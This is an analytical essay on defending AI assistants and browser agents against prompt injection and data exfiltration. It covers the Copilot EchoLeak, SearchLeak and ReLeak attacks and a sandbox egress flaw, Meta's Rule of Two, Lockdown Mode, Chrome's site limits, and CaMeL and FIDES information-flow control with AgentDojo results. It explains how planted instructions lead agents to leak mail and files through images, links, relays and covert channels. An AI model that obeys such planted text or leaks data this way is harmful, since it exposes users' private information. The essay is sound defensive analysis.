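The sandbox attack (CVE-2026-78501) is the most troubling for a designer. Microsoft states in its documentation that the machines running Copilot's code allow no traffic in or out, and that this prevents exfiltration. Because this restriction is enforced outside the model, it should hold even when the model has been manipulated, yet the researchers got code in the sandbox to send data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov could not confirm scores for the other two flaws.

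### Closing the channels

The simplest control is not to load remote content that the model has put into an answer. The program that displays the answer can still show charts it made itself, or pictures it fetched without using an address the model wrote. This would have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Bing attack in ReLeak, with the modest drawback that the assistant would show fewer pictures. Varonis points out that the check has to happen at the moment of display, not afterwards. The same rule should apply to any document the assistant saves. Clickable links can still leak data, so the program should remove links to outside sites, or at least those whose addresses the model wrote.

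If some remote content has to load, the next best protection is a strict list of permitted destinations. Microsoft's list in 2025 had nearly thirty entries, eleven of which covered every subdomain of a domain. One of these was sharepoint.com, where outsiders can have their own sites. Varonis advises treating any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a route by which data could leave. A stricter list would name the exact locations of the icons and images that the product needs. It would also have to apply to both the browser and Microsoft's servers, because the final request in all three image attacks came from one of Microsoft's own machines.

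Requests leaving a sandbox should also be checked at the edge of the network. InfoQ (2026) describes Microsoft's newer sandboxes for agents, in which a proxy blocks any request to an unlisted destination, whatever the software inside permits. This description comes from a product announcement, not from a test by attackers. After ReLeak, a company would be wise to run hostile code in its own sandbox before relying on a vendor's statement that nothing can get out. It can also load only the spreadsheet columns that a calculation needs, so that a failure exposes less data.

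All of these controls restrict how data leaves. Ravia's principle suggests keeping outside mail and internal data apart during retrieval. A question about parental leave would retrieve the company's policy documents but no mail from strangers. When the user asks about a stranger's email, the program would load that email without internal files or any earlier turns of the conversation that contain them. This would have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks regardless of the outgoing channel, but not SearchLeak, whose instructions came through a link.

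Separating outside mail from internal data inconveniences users more than blocking pictures does. Someone comparing a supplier's quote with the department's budget needs both in the same context. Outside mail is also hard to identify, because a stranger's message looks internal once a colleague has forwarded it. The program would have to track where a passage originally came from, and researchers have developed information-flow labels for this purpose.

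### Microsoft's account of its defences

In July 2025, the month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The probabilistic defences are carefully written system prompts; Spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later beat; and Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages.

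Microsoft doesn't expect to catch every injection and writes that it designs its systems so that a successful one does no harm. Customers can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also uses ordinary code to block known methods of exfiltration. Where neither is enough, it asks for the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

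This design is sensible and close to what most independent researchers recommend, but its weak point is that it covers only "known" techniques. Microsoft says that when the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Copilot could leak data through images, it blocked that technique and then looked for variants, as it says it does with every report. Outside researchers nevertheless found two more variants, SearchLeak and the Bing attack in ReLeak, both published in 2026. The consent step did not help either, because users are asked only about actions that a designer has recognised as sending something.

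The file labels would have limited the damage in all five attacks, but only for files that the customer had labelled and excluded. An ordinary email containing a colleague's medical news would probably have no label.

In separate guidance for developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and giving agents only short-lived privileges. It also lists, without figures, the drawbacks of using many layers of defense: slower responses, false alarms that block legitimate work, and continuing effort by several teams.

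### Is the charge of too little progress fair?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, and customers have less reason to buy them if they believe Microsoft has the problem under control. Varonis has a similar interest. Ravia's EchoLeak report ends by recommending the guardrails that Aim Labs had built.

Microsoft assigned the flaws numbers and fixed them, so the vendors' sales motive gives little reason to doubt that the flaws existed. That motive is a better reason to be careful about the remedy they sell. A guardrail that tries to recognise attacks as they happen may be worth having, but adaptive tests of detectors suggest it will miss some, and a vendor's report of a flaw in another company's product isn't evidence that its own product works.

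The number of published attacks could have risen even if each Copilot feature had become safer, because Copilot gained new abilities during the period and researchers got better tools. Microsoft also closed every reported route without customers having to do anything. In a later statement, Microsoft says that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours, and that its protections evolve as people identify new techniques.

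The reuse of Bing as a relay is much stronger evidence for Cato's complaint. Microsoft had published a commitment to look for variants, the relay was on a list that outsiders had already examined, and SearchLeak had demonstrated it in public. Even so, the fix for the Bing attack in ReLeak came at least 87 days after the report, whereas the sandbox fix took 50 days at most. Cato's complaint therefore seems fair, at least for outgoing channels. Without the number of failed attempts, three successful attacks are weak evidence about whether Copilot's model has become harder to manipulate.

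The lack of known victims is more reassuring for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft, which can search its own servers' logs, confirmed that no customers were affected by EchoLeak. For ReLeak, the assurance comes from Cato, which was not aware of any affected customers or real attacks but would have had no obvious way of seeing them. On a company's network, data theft through Bing would look much like an employee using Bing.

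### Can patching each channel ever be complete?

Other researchers have found more ways to get data out of Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger did so through Copilot's web page preview, a flaw Microsoft has since patched. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, another chain of flaws found by Varonis. It leaked sensitive data, and Microsoft has patched it too. Such flaws are also becoming easier to find. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents, under human direction, to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Microsoft can do the same before it releases a feature, with better access to the system.

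A complete list of channels may be impossible even in principle. Microsoft's 2025 account mentions covert channels, in which an outsider learns something merely from whether the agent used a tool. Each such observation reveals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty observations are enough to reveal a six-digit login code, because they can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. One observation may be enough to reveal personal data, such as whether an employee is pregnant.

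Blocking the agent's programs from reaching any outside address by default still works much better than patching one channel after another. The company then only has to check a short list of permitted destinations, and whether any of them passes data on, instead of anticipating every trick for writing a link. As long as the block holds, it stops bulk theft of files and mail, but an attacker could still use slow channels that carry little data at a time.

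Copilot is hard to close off in this way because its value comes from its connections to Teams, SharePoint, Bing and other services, several of which routinely fetch content from the internet. A company that uses it should expect someone to find another way to extract data, and can limit the loss in advance by restricting which files and mailboxes Copilot can search.

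## The Rule of Two: limiting what one agent may combine

Restricting which mailboxes Copilot can search reduces what an attacker gains by manipulating it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns limits of this kind into a general design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without human supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

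- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

Meta cites Willison's three conditions for data theft as an inspiration, but its rule covers more than theft. An agent that can delete files has the rule's last property even if it cannot send anything out. A payroll system counts as sensitive even if the agent never reads a salary.

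### From browser code to AI agents

The name "Rule of Two" comes from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, their code may combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. C++, for example, is unsafe because a bug can let a malicious file corrupt a program's memory and take control of the program. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019.

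Chromium's programmers can often comply easily by rewriting risky code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, after which it may handle hostile input at high privilege. An agent's developer can't do the equivalent, because nobody has built a model that reliably ignores instructions in the data it reads. Under Chromium's rule, the model itself would count as one of the agent's two permitted properties, so the agent could either handle untrusted input or have high privilege, but not both. Meta's rule is more lenient because it splits privilege into access to data and the ability to act, and an agent that handles untrusted input may have one of them.

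The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, included the rule in its guidance on AI agents in February 2026. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) presents it as a minimum that organisations must never go below. (It dates the browser rule to 2021, but Chromium's text quotes bug counts from March 2019, which fits Willison's date better.) Its example is an agent that replies to email automatically. The agent receives mail that nobody has checked for attacks, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts on its own, so the AEPD would not allow it. It accepts three pairings:

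- An agent with unchecked input and sensitive information may take no automatic action without human supervision.
- An agent with sensitive information and automatic actions may use only information whose integrity and security the organisation can guarantee.
- An agent with unchecked input and automatic actions may not reach sensitive information or personal data.

The AEPD says that "action" includes writing to the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information elsewhere in the organisation. Its last pairing also excludes all personal data. Taken literally, that rules out unsupervised replies to almost any email from the public, since an email normally contains somebody's name and address. The AEPD adds that the rule covers only cybersecurity, so an agent can comply with it and still break data protection law.

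### What the inbox assistant loses

| What the assistant can still do | What the developer removes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read all mail and files | Acting without approval | Automatic replies, forwarding and filing |
| Read private data and send mail by itself | Mail from people the user has not vetted | Help with messages from new clients, unfamiliar clinics and other strangers |
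| Read strangers' mail and reply by itself | The mailbox, files and other private data | Nearly everything that depends on knowing the user |

Most people would lose the least by giving up unsupervised action. Meta suggests that the assistant could still send mail to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The restriction has to cover every outgoing channel, not only email, as the attacks on Copilot showed. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may visit web addresses returned by a trusted source but not ones it has constructed itself. A list of trusted recipients would not have stopped the leak in Qu and colleagues' debugging example, because the report went to the right teammate.

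Accepting mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, would stop the stranger's email about the medical letters, but not an attacker who had taken over a friend's account or a friend who innocently forwarded the stranger's message. Old mail is a bigger problem because most mailboxes are full of messages from strangers. An assistant that searches the archive to answer a friend is reading untrusted content again, so the filter has to cover search results as well as new mail. Chromium sets a far higher standard for trust, requiring cryptographic proof that the data comes from a company the browser's makers can trust.

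Meta's example of an email agent with no private data runs in a test environment, which suggests that this kind of agent would be of little use in an ordinary inbox. Such an agent might suit a public enquiries address where every answer comes from a published price list.

### Splitting the work between agents

A developer can recover some of the lost function by giving the properties to different agents. Chromium already does this with ordinary programs. A process with few privileges opens a complicated file, extracts what the browser needs and passes it to a more privileged process in a simple, fixed format. If an attacker uses a malicious picture to take over the first process, they can send little except a grid of pixels to the second.

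The inbox assistant could work the same way. One agent, with no tools and no access to the rest of the mailbox, would read each stranger's message and fill in a form with the message type (from a fixed list) and a proposed meeting date. Ordinary code would reject anything that didn't fit the form. A second agent, with access to the calendar and the sending tool, would see only the form and reply with a free slot. The stranger's request for medical letters would not reach the second agent, because the form has no field for it.

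The split fails if the first agent passes on a summary in its own words. "The sender would like the latest medical letters at this address" is an accurate summary, but it passes the attack to an agent that can carry it out. Text passed between agents can bring both exposure to strangers and private data with it, while the power to act stays with whichever agent has the tool. A developer should therefore count properties across the whole chain. If an exposed agent passes free text to one with a mailbox and a sending tool, the two count as a single agent with all three properties under the rule.

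A fixed format blocks instructions more reliably than it blocks false information. Chromium warns that a value can still be untrustworthy after a program has read it safely, as when a file path points somewhere it shouldn't. Similarly, a form with a field for the clinic's address would still pass on the stranger's false address. The format also makes the system somewhat less useful, because the second agent cannot answer a question that the form's designer didn't foresee.

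Meta also allows a single agent to switch from one pairing to another during a session, provided it cannot switch back. The assistant could research a treatment on the web without access to private data, then lose its connection for the rest of the session and open the user's medical letters. An injection from a web page might still be in its context but could not send the letters out. The reverse order is unsafe because the text of the letters stays in the assistant's context even after it loses access to the files, and a web request could carry that text out. Even the safe order can fail if the agent has memory. A note saved while the connection is off may be loaded in a later session when it is on, so the AEPD is right to treat writing to memory as an action.

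### Harm with only two properties

A clinic's booking agent might read patients' emails and change appointments but have no access to medical files. If the clinic doesn't regard its calendar as sensitive, the agent satisfies Meta's rule and needs no supervision. An outsider could then cancel someone's operation by planting an instruction in an email. No data would leak, but the patient's record would be wrong. Meta's rule mentions sensitive systems, so it could cover this case, but only if the clinic recognises its calendar as one. The AEPD's version covers it more clearly because patients' appointments are personal data.

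The rule does not address slanted or false summaries, because Meta classes misinformation in an answer as a lower-consequence outcome. That may be fair for a restaurant recommendation but quite wrong for a summary of a letter about a change of medication. The rule also does not cover mistakes an agent makes without an attacker's involvement, such as deleting the wrong folder.

Meta writes that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks. This holds for one attack path, in which an attacker's text reaches the agent, the agent accesses private data, and the data is sent out. It also requires ordinary code to block whichever property the agent is supposed to lack. Meta reports no experiments, so the case for the rule rests on logic. That logic is sound for a simple agent, because a program with no outgoing channel can't send anything.

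Human approval is the weakest part of the rule. An agent may have all three properties if a person approves its actions, but Meta itself mentions users who confirm warnings blindly, and frequent prompts make that more likely. Even a careful user would approve an email that sends her letters to what she believes is her clinic's new address. For background tasks, where asking a person is disruptive, Meta is researching "oversight agents" to approve actions instead. The decision would then depend on a model again, and the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues give little reason to rely on one.

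### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations' ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the optional setting is for a small group of users, such as executives at prominent organisations, and most people do not need it. In this mode, ChatGPT can still read untrusted content and private data, but it loses most of its ways to send data out.

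For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode reads stored copies of web pages inside the company's own network, so the attacker's server receives no request that could carry stolen data. The user may get an old page, or none. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, blocks network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor, and may leave images out of answers.

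Connected apps, such as a mailbox, are harder to lock down. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode blocked live access and writing to them. The current help page says that on personal and small-business accounts, the mode blocks live access and writing only when they conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, an administrator chooses the apps. OpenAI advises administrators to let an app write only if they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. This is a good test, because saving a note in a shared folder can leak data if an outsider can open the folder.

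The mode has other gaps. It doesn't restrict network access in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and personal users can switch it off for a single chat. It also leaves memory on, so if planted text reached ChatGPT's memory during a locked chat, it could influence a later unlocked one. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents exfiltration, and warns that an injection in an uploaded file can still distort an answer.

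Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined data thief. OpenAI seems to have become less reassuring on this point. An earlier version of its FAQ, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", but the current version has dropped that phrase. There appears to be no published independent test of Lockdown Mode. Such tests can contradict a vendor's claims, as when Cato's researchers found that traffic could leave Copilot's sandbox, which Microsoft's documentation had ruled out.

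### Chrome's limits on sites

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading data on another. An origin is the protocol, host name and port in a web address, so it roughly corresponds to one site. An agent can get around this policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it read into a page on another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends extending the policy to agents.

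Google had announced its own approach the month before, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant. The browser keeps everything else from the model, including frames, which are parts of a page that come from another site, such as adverts. If the model writes a web address, a separate check in ordinary code lets the agent open it only if it is known and public. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password.

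An agent under these limits can still have all three of Meta's properties, but each property reaches fewer sites. If the user asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, an injection on the recipe page shouldn't be able to reach her webmail, which is on neither list. If she asks it to copy an address from her webmail into an online form, both sites are on the lists, and an attacker could use the form to request more than the address. When the agent tries to open a new site, a model judges whether the site is relevant. This model is a variant of Chrome's "critic", which vets the agent's actions. Parker writes that web content cannot poison the critic directly. A manipulated agent might still propose a harmful action that looks relevant.

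Chrome's first version kept only the list of sites where the agent may act. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* and found that Chrome's agent read frames from other sites. An attacker needs this weakness to steal data from one site through another, as the researchers did against ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome's agent did not follow the instructions on their test page, but they tried only simple ones. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits its agent to sites strictly relevant to the task, but did not say whether it now hides unrelated frames.

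A larger test in June, described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covered five browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas but not Chrome. The agent first handled private information on one site, such as a pharmacy, and then visited a page containing an injection. Atlas copied the private data into the attacker's page in 99 of 150 runs. When the page was a Google Form, which the attacker controlled completely, Atlas did so in 29 of 30. Data also crossed between sites with no attacker present. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked the agent to write a summary in a text box on that page, the agent in the open-source browser BrowserOS included the frame's data every time.

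Wang and colleagues then changed BrowserOS to label all data with the site it came from and to ask the user before the agent writes it to a different site. Unauthorised transfers in their benchmark fell to zero, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer. But a transfer counts as authorised if the user approves it, so in real use the protection would depend on how carefully people read the approval requests.

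### Should agents have the most sensitive data at all?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner go further than any of these products and recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", although in their online summary, last updated in April, they only advise caution.

A narrower version of this view would let people use agents but keep the most sensitive data away from them. The argument is strongest for data such as a medical diagnosis, which can't be replaced after a leak the way a bank can replace a card number. Withholding data also protects it when the list of outgoing channels is incomplete or the user isn't paying attention.

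One obvious objection to the rule is that an agent's usefulness depends on its access. A patient who wants help arranging treatment needs an assistant that can read the letters about it. Google is giving its agents more access. Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, reports that Google's agent can now use a person's signed-in accounts and saved credentials, with permission. The AEPD considers irrational rejection of agents as harmful as uncritical acceptance, and points out that an agent can process sensitive data without exposing it to human staff. This is a real benefit in an office, where snooping by a colleague may be more likely than hacking.

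Withholding still seems the right default for data that few tasks require, and the loss of function can be small. Chrome's model has no direct access to saved passwords, but the agent can still sign in to sites because the browser supplies the password once the user agrees. Medical letters are harder to withhold because the model has to read them to help with them, and they arrive in the same inbox as other mail. The user could ask her clinic to write to a separate mailbox that the assistant normally can't open. When she needs help with a letter, she could give the assistant access to that mailbox in a new session, with every outgoing channel switched off.

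## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking data and controlling where it may go

Switching off every outgoing channel protects the user's medical letters, but it stops the assistant from sending a letter back to the clinic that wrote it. Information-flow control can allow that transfer while blocking one to a stranger. A program labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, keeps the labels attached as the agent works, and checks them before every tool call. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics for ordinary software in 1976. Two research systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, apply that mathematics to AI agents.

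### How labels combine

A label has two parts. Integrity records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, with T for trusted and U for untrusted. Confidentiality records who may read the data, as a set of people R. When an agent merges two pieces of data, for instance by summarising them together, the result gets the label

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i is T only if i₁ and i₂ are both T. One untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted, because it could have influenced any part of it. Only people who may read both sources may read the result, because it could reveal something about either.

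This arithmetic can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes may be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

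### Two rules, applied to the stranger's email

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduce FIDES and two rules for checking labels:

- Trusted action: allow a tool call only if the decision to make it, and every argument that needs to be trusted, has integrity T.
- Permitted flow: allow data with permitted readers R to go to recipients S only if S ⊆ R, meaning that every recipient is already a permitted reader.

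Suppose the inbox assistant has read the stranger's email and one of the medical letters, which the user keeps in her own files.

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | Everyone |
| The stranger's email | U | {user, stranger} |
| The medical letter | T | {user, clinic} |
| The model's context after reading all three | U | {user} |

(Costa and colleagues treat the user's request as public by default. A designer might change that if users are likely to type their symptoms into it.)

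If the email gets the model to write the letter's contents into a message to the stranger, the call fails both rules because the decision came from a context with integrity U and the stranger is not in {user}. The check is ordinary code that compares labels, so a more persuasive email would not change the result.

A system also needs a policy on when each rule applies. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the trusted-action rule to consequential tools, such as one that deletes files. For tools that send data out, they allow a call that satisfies either rule. The user can order the assistant to send her letter to a new specialist, because a decision made in a trusted context counts as her own. An assistant that has read a stranger's mail can still send data to people already allowed to read it.

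But the labels also block harmless work. The assistant in the table can no longer write to the clinic about the clinic's own letter, because the stranger's email has left the user as the only permitted reader. Nothing restores the old label, so one unsolicited message can restrict the assistant for the rest of the session. CaMeL and FIDES both deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

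### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them, stores content in variables, and shows the privileged model only the variables' names.

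When the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email into a variable, have the quarantined model summarise it into a second variable, and display the result. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary. The controller may pass back an answer that it can verify, such as a category from a fixed list, much as the exposed agent in the split inbox assistant could only fill in a form. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

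*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further flaw that DeepMind's researchers found. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model has to use the quarantined model to find the address, and a line planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a related example, in which the quarantined model copies the user's private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

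### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL keeps the two models and adds labels. In the paper's example, a user asks for Bob to be sent the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes.

The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python. In simplified form, the program might be:

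```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(document, to=address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program one line at a time. Only the interpreter can call tools. When it reaches a line that extracts something from the notes, it gives the question and the notes to the quarantined model and stores the answer.

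The interpreter also tags every value. DeepMind calls these tags capabilities, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes them as a record of the value's sources and permitted readers. The address came from the notes, so its tags list the notes as a source. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". A system can also respond to a denial by asking the user whether to allow the call.

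Without an injection, the quarantined model returns the right document name and Bob's real address. Other people can edit the notes, so the address doesn't count as trusted. But if Bob already has permission to read the document, a policy based on read permissions lets the interpreter send him the document.

Suppose someone has planted a line in the notes giving the stranger's address as Bob's. The program already exists, so the line can't add a step that searches the mailbox or deletes a file. It can only change what the quarantined model returns. The variable now holds the stranger's address, and because the stranger isn't a permitted reader, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

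In practice, the interpreter would often prompt the user even without an attack, since people tend to ask for documents they can't already open. If Bob isn't yet a permitted reader, she sees the same question either way and has to notice whether the address is really his. A policy could instead allow any address in her contacts without asking, but the planted line could then cause the document to be sent to the wrong colleague.

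An attacker could also change the document's name instead of the address, so that Bob receives the salary file. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow this, but one that compares the recipient with the file's permitted readers would block it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, works through a similar case in which the program fixes the message's subject and body, so an injection cannot change them. The recipient's address keeps its untrusted label because the quarantined model took it from an email.

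CaMeL has a privacy advantage even when there is no attacker. The company running the privileged model receives the user's request but none of her mail or files. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could do it, perhaps on the user's own computer. Willison points out that her private data would then never reach the company running the privileged model.

### How FIDES differs

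CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before the system reads any data. FIDES's planning model works in the usual agent loop, so it can adapt, but the system has to control what the model sees at each turn.

FIDES hides data in a variable only if showing it would make the label on the planning model's context more restrictive. If the mail tool returns a list of messages, the model might see a trusted timestamp next to placeholders for the subject and body. It can pass a placeholder to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. It can also open the variable and read the text, but then its context takes on the text's label and the rules block more of its later actions. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a plan in CaMeL can't depend on tool results at all.

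In FIDES, a label can also record how much information an answer could carry. A choice between n options carries at most log₂ n bits, whereas free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer from a stranger's email but not on free text from the same email.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to check her email for a meeting request and add the meeting to her calendar if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A stranger's email could still put a fake meeting in her calendar, but it couldn't make the assistant forward her emails. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their tests because most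 tasks didn't need them, so their results are little evidence of how well this part of the design works.

### What AgentDojo measures

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks, such as scheduling a payment, and 36 attacker goals. A tester pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

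Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a company paying by the token would pay almost three times as much. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters, and attributed this to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and the additional calls to the quarantined model.

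FIDES lost more. The table gives the share of user tasks completed with no attack under way, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text restores much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Today's models plan much better than either, so they probably fail fewer tasks because of trouble with variables. But a better planner can't complete tasks that the policy blocks on purpose, and Costa and colleagues found that these accounted for most of the failures with GPT-4o.

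No attack succeeded against any agent with the checks on, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. These figures exclude cases that AgentDojo's own code misjudged. With the checks off, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack used. This guaranteed that the labels covered every attack in the test, whereas a company with a real mailbox has to work out for itself where attackers can write. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, like most of the tests that the twelve model-level defences had once passed. If the labels and policies are right, the result follows from the logic of the checks, so the experiment is more informative about the drawbacks of the checks than about their security.

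### Are the costs overstated?

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that these comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because the protected agent is scored on what it finishes alone, while the undefended agent gets credit for actions that a careful company would make a person approve. When they required approval for every consequential action, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help. FIDES, which needed approval only for actions that failed a check, completed 50.1%.

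Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It gives the planning model the labels and policies in advance, so the model can look for a plan that the policies allow. With a different model, o4-mini, it reduced the number of approvals across the benchmark from 36.8 to 19.2 on average, while the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

Prudentia asks fewer questions partly because it lets the user vouch for a whole message. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask her once whether she trusts the email instead of asking her to approve each job. But if a stranger has added an eleventh job that she doesn't notice, the assistant will treat it as her own instruction. The experiment can't measure this risk because the researchers assumed that the user would catch every malicious action.

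They are right that an agent which asks about everything isn't really an alternative. The argument is weaker for people who would otherwise run an agent with no approvals, as many do, because the drop in completed tasks is a real loss for them.

### Tasks that depend on what a stranger wrote

An agent can't plan how to carry out some requests until it has read something. If the user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", a privileged model that can't see the email doesn't know which actions to put in its program. According to Costa and colleagues, the right actions depend on the data the agent reads in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

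FIDES can handle such a request if the designer knows the options in advance, by having the quarantined model choose from a list. Otherwise the user has to vouch for the email or approve the actions. This seems reasonable for many of the banking tasks, which involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. An attacker could exploit an agent that follows payment instructions in a file, so a person ought to look at the file first. The requirement is harder to justify in ordinary office work, where much of an assistant's job is following up on other people's messages.

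### When the labels are wrong

The checks work only if the labels are correct. CaMeL and FIDES both trust whatever the user types, so if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into a request, the system treats that text as the user's own. Software can also lose a label while processing data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of CaMeL's published code, values extracted by the quarantined model could lose their untrusted label, after which the policies let them through.

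Developers will also forget to add labels. In the version of FIDES that Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. This is the worst default for personal data, because if a developer forgets to label the tool that reads medical files, FIDES will let the agent send the files' contents to anyone. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. Unlabelled tools should count as untrusted, and their results should count as private. Microsoft's later post suggests that software could automatically label results from the open web as untrusted and results from any tool that requires a login as private.

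### Side channels

Labels on data can miss side channels, which leak information through a system's actions, like the covert channels Microsoft mentions in its account of Copilot. Suppose a user tells her assistant to accept an invitation unless her latest letter mentions surgery. If the assistant declines, an organiser who knows about the instruction learns that the letter mentions surgery, even if the reply contains nothing from the letter.

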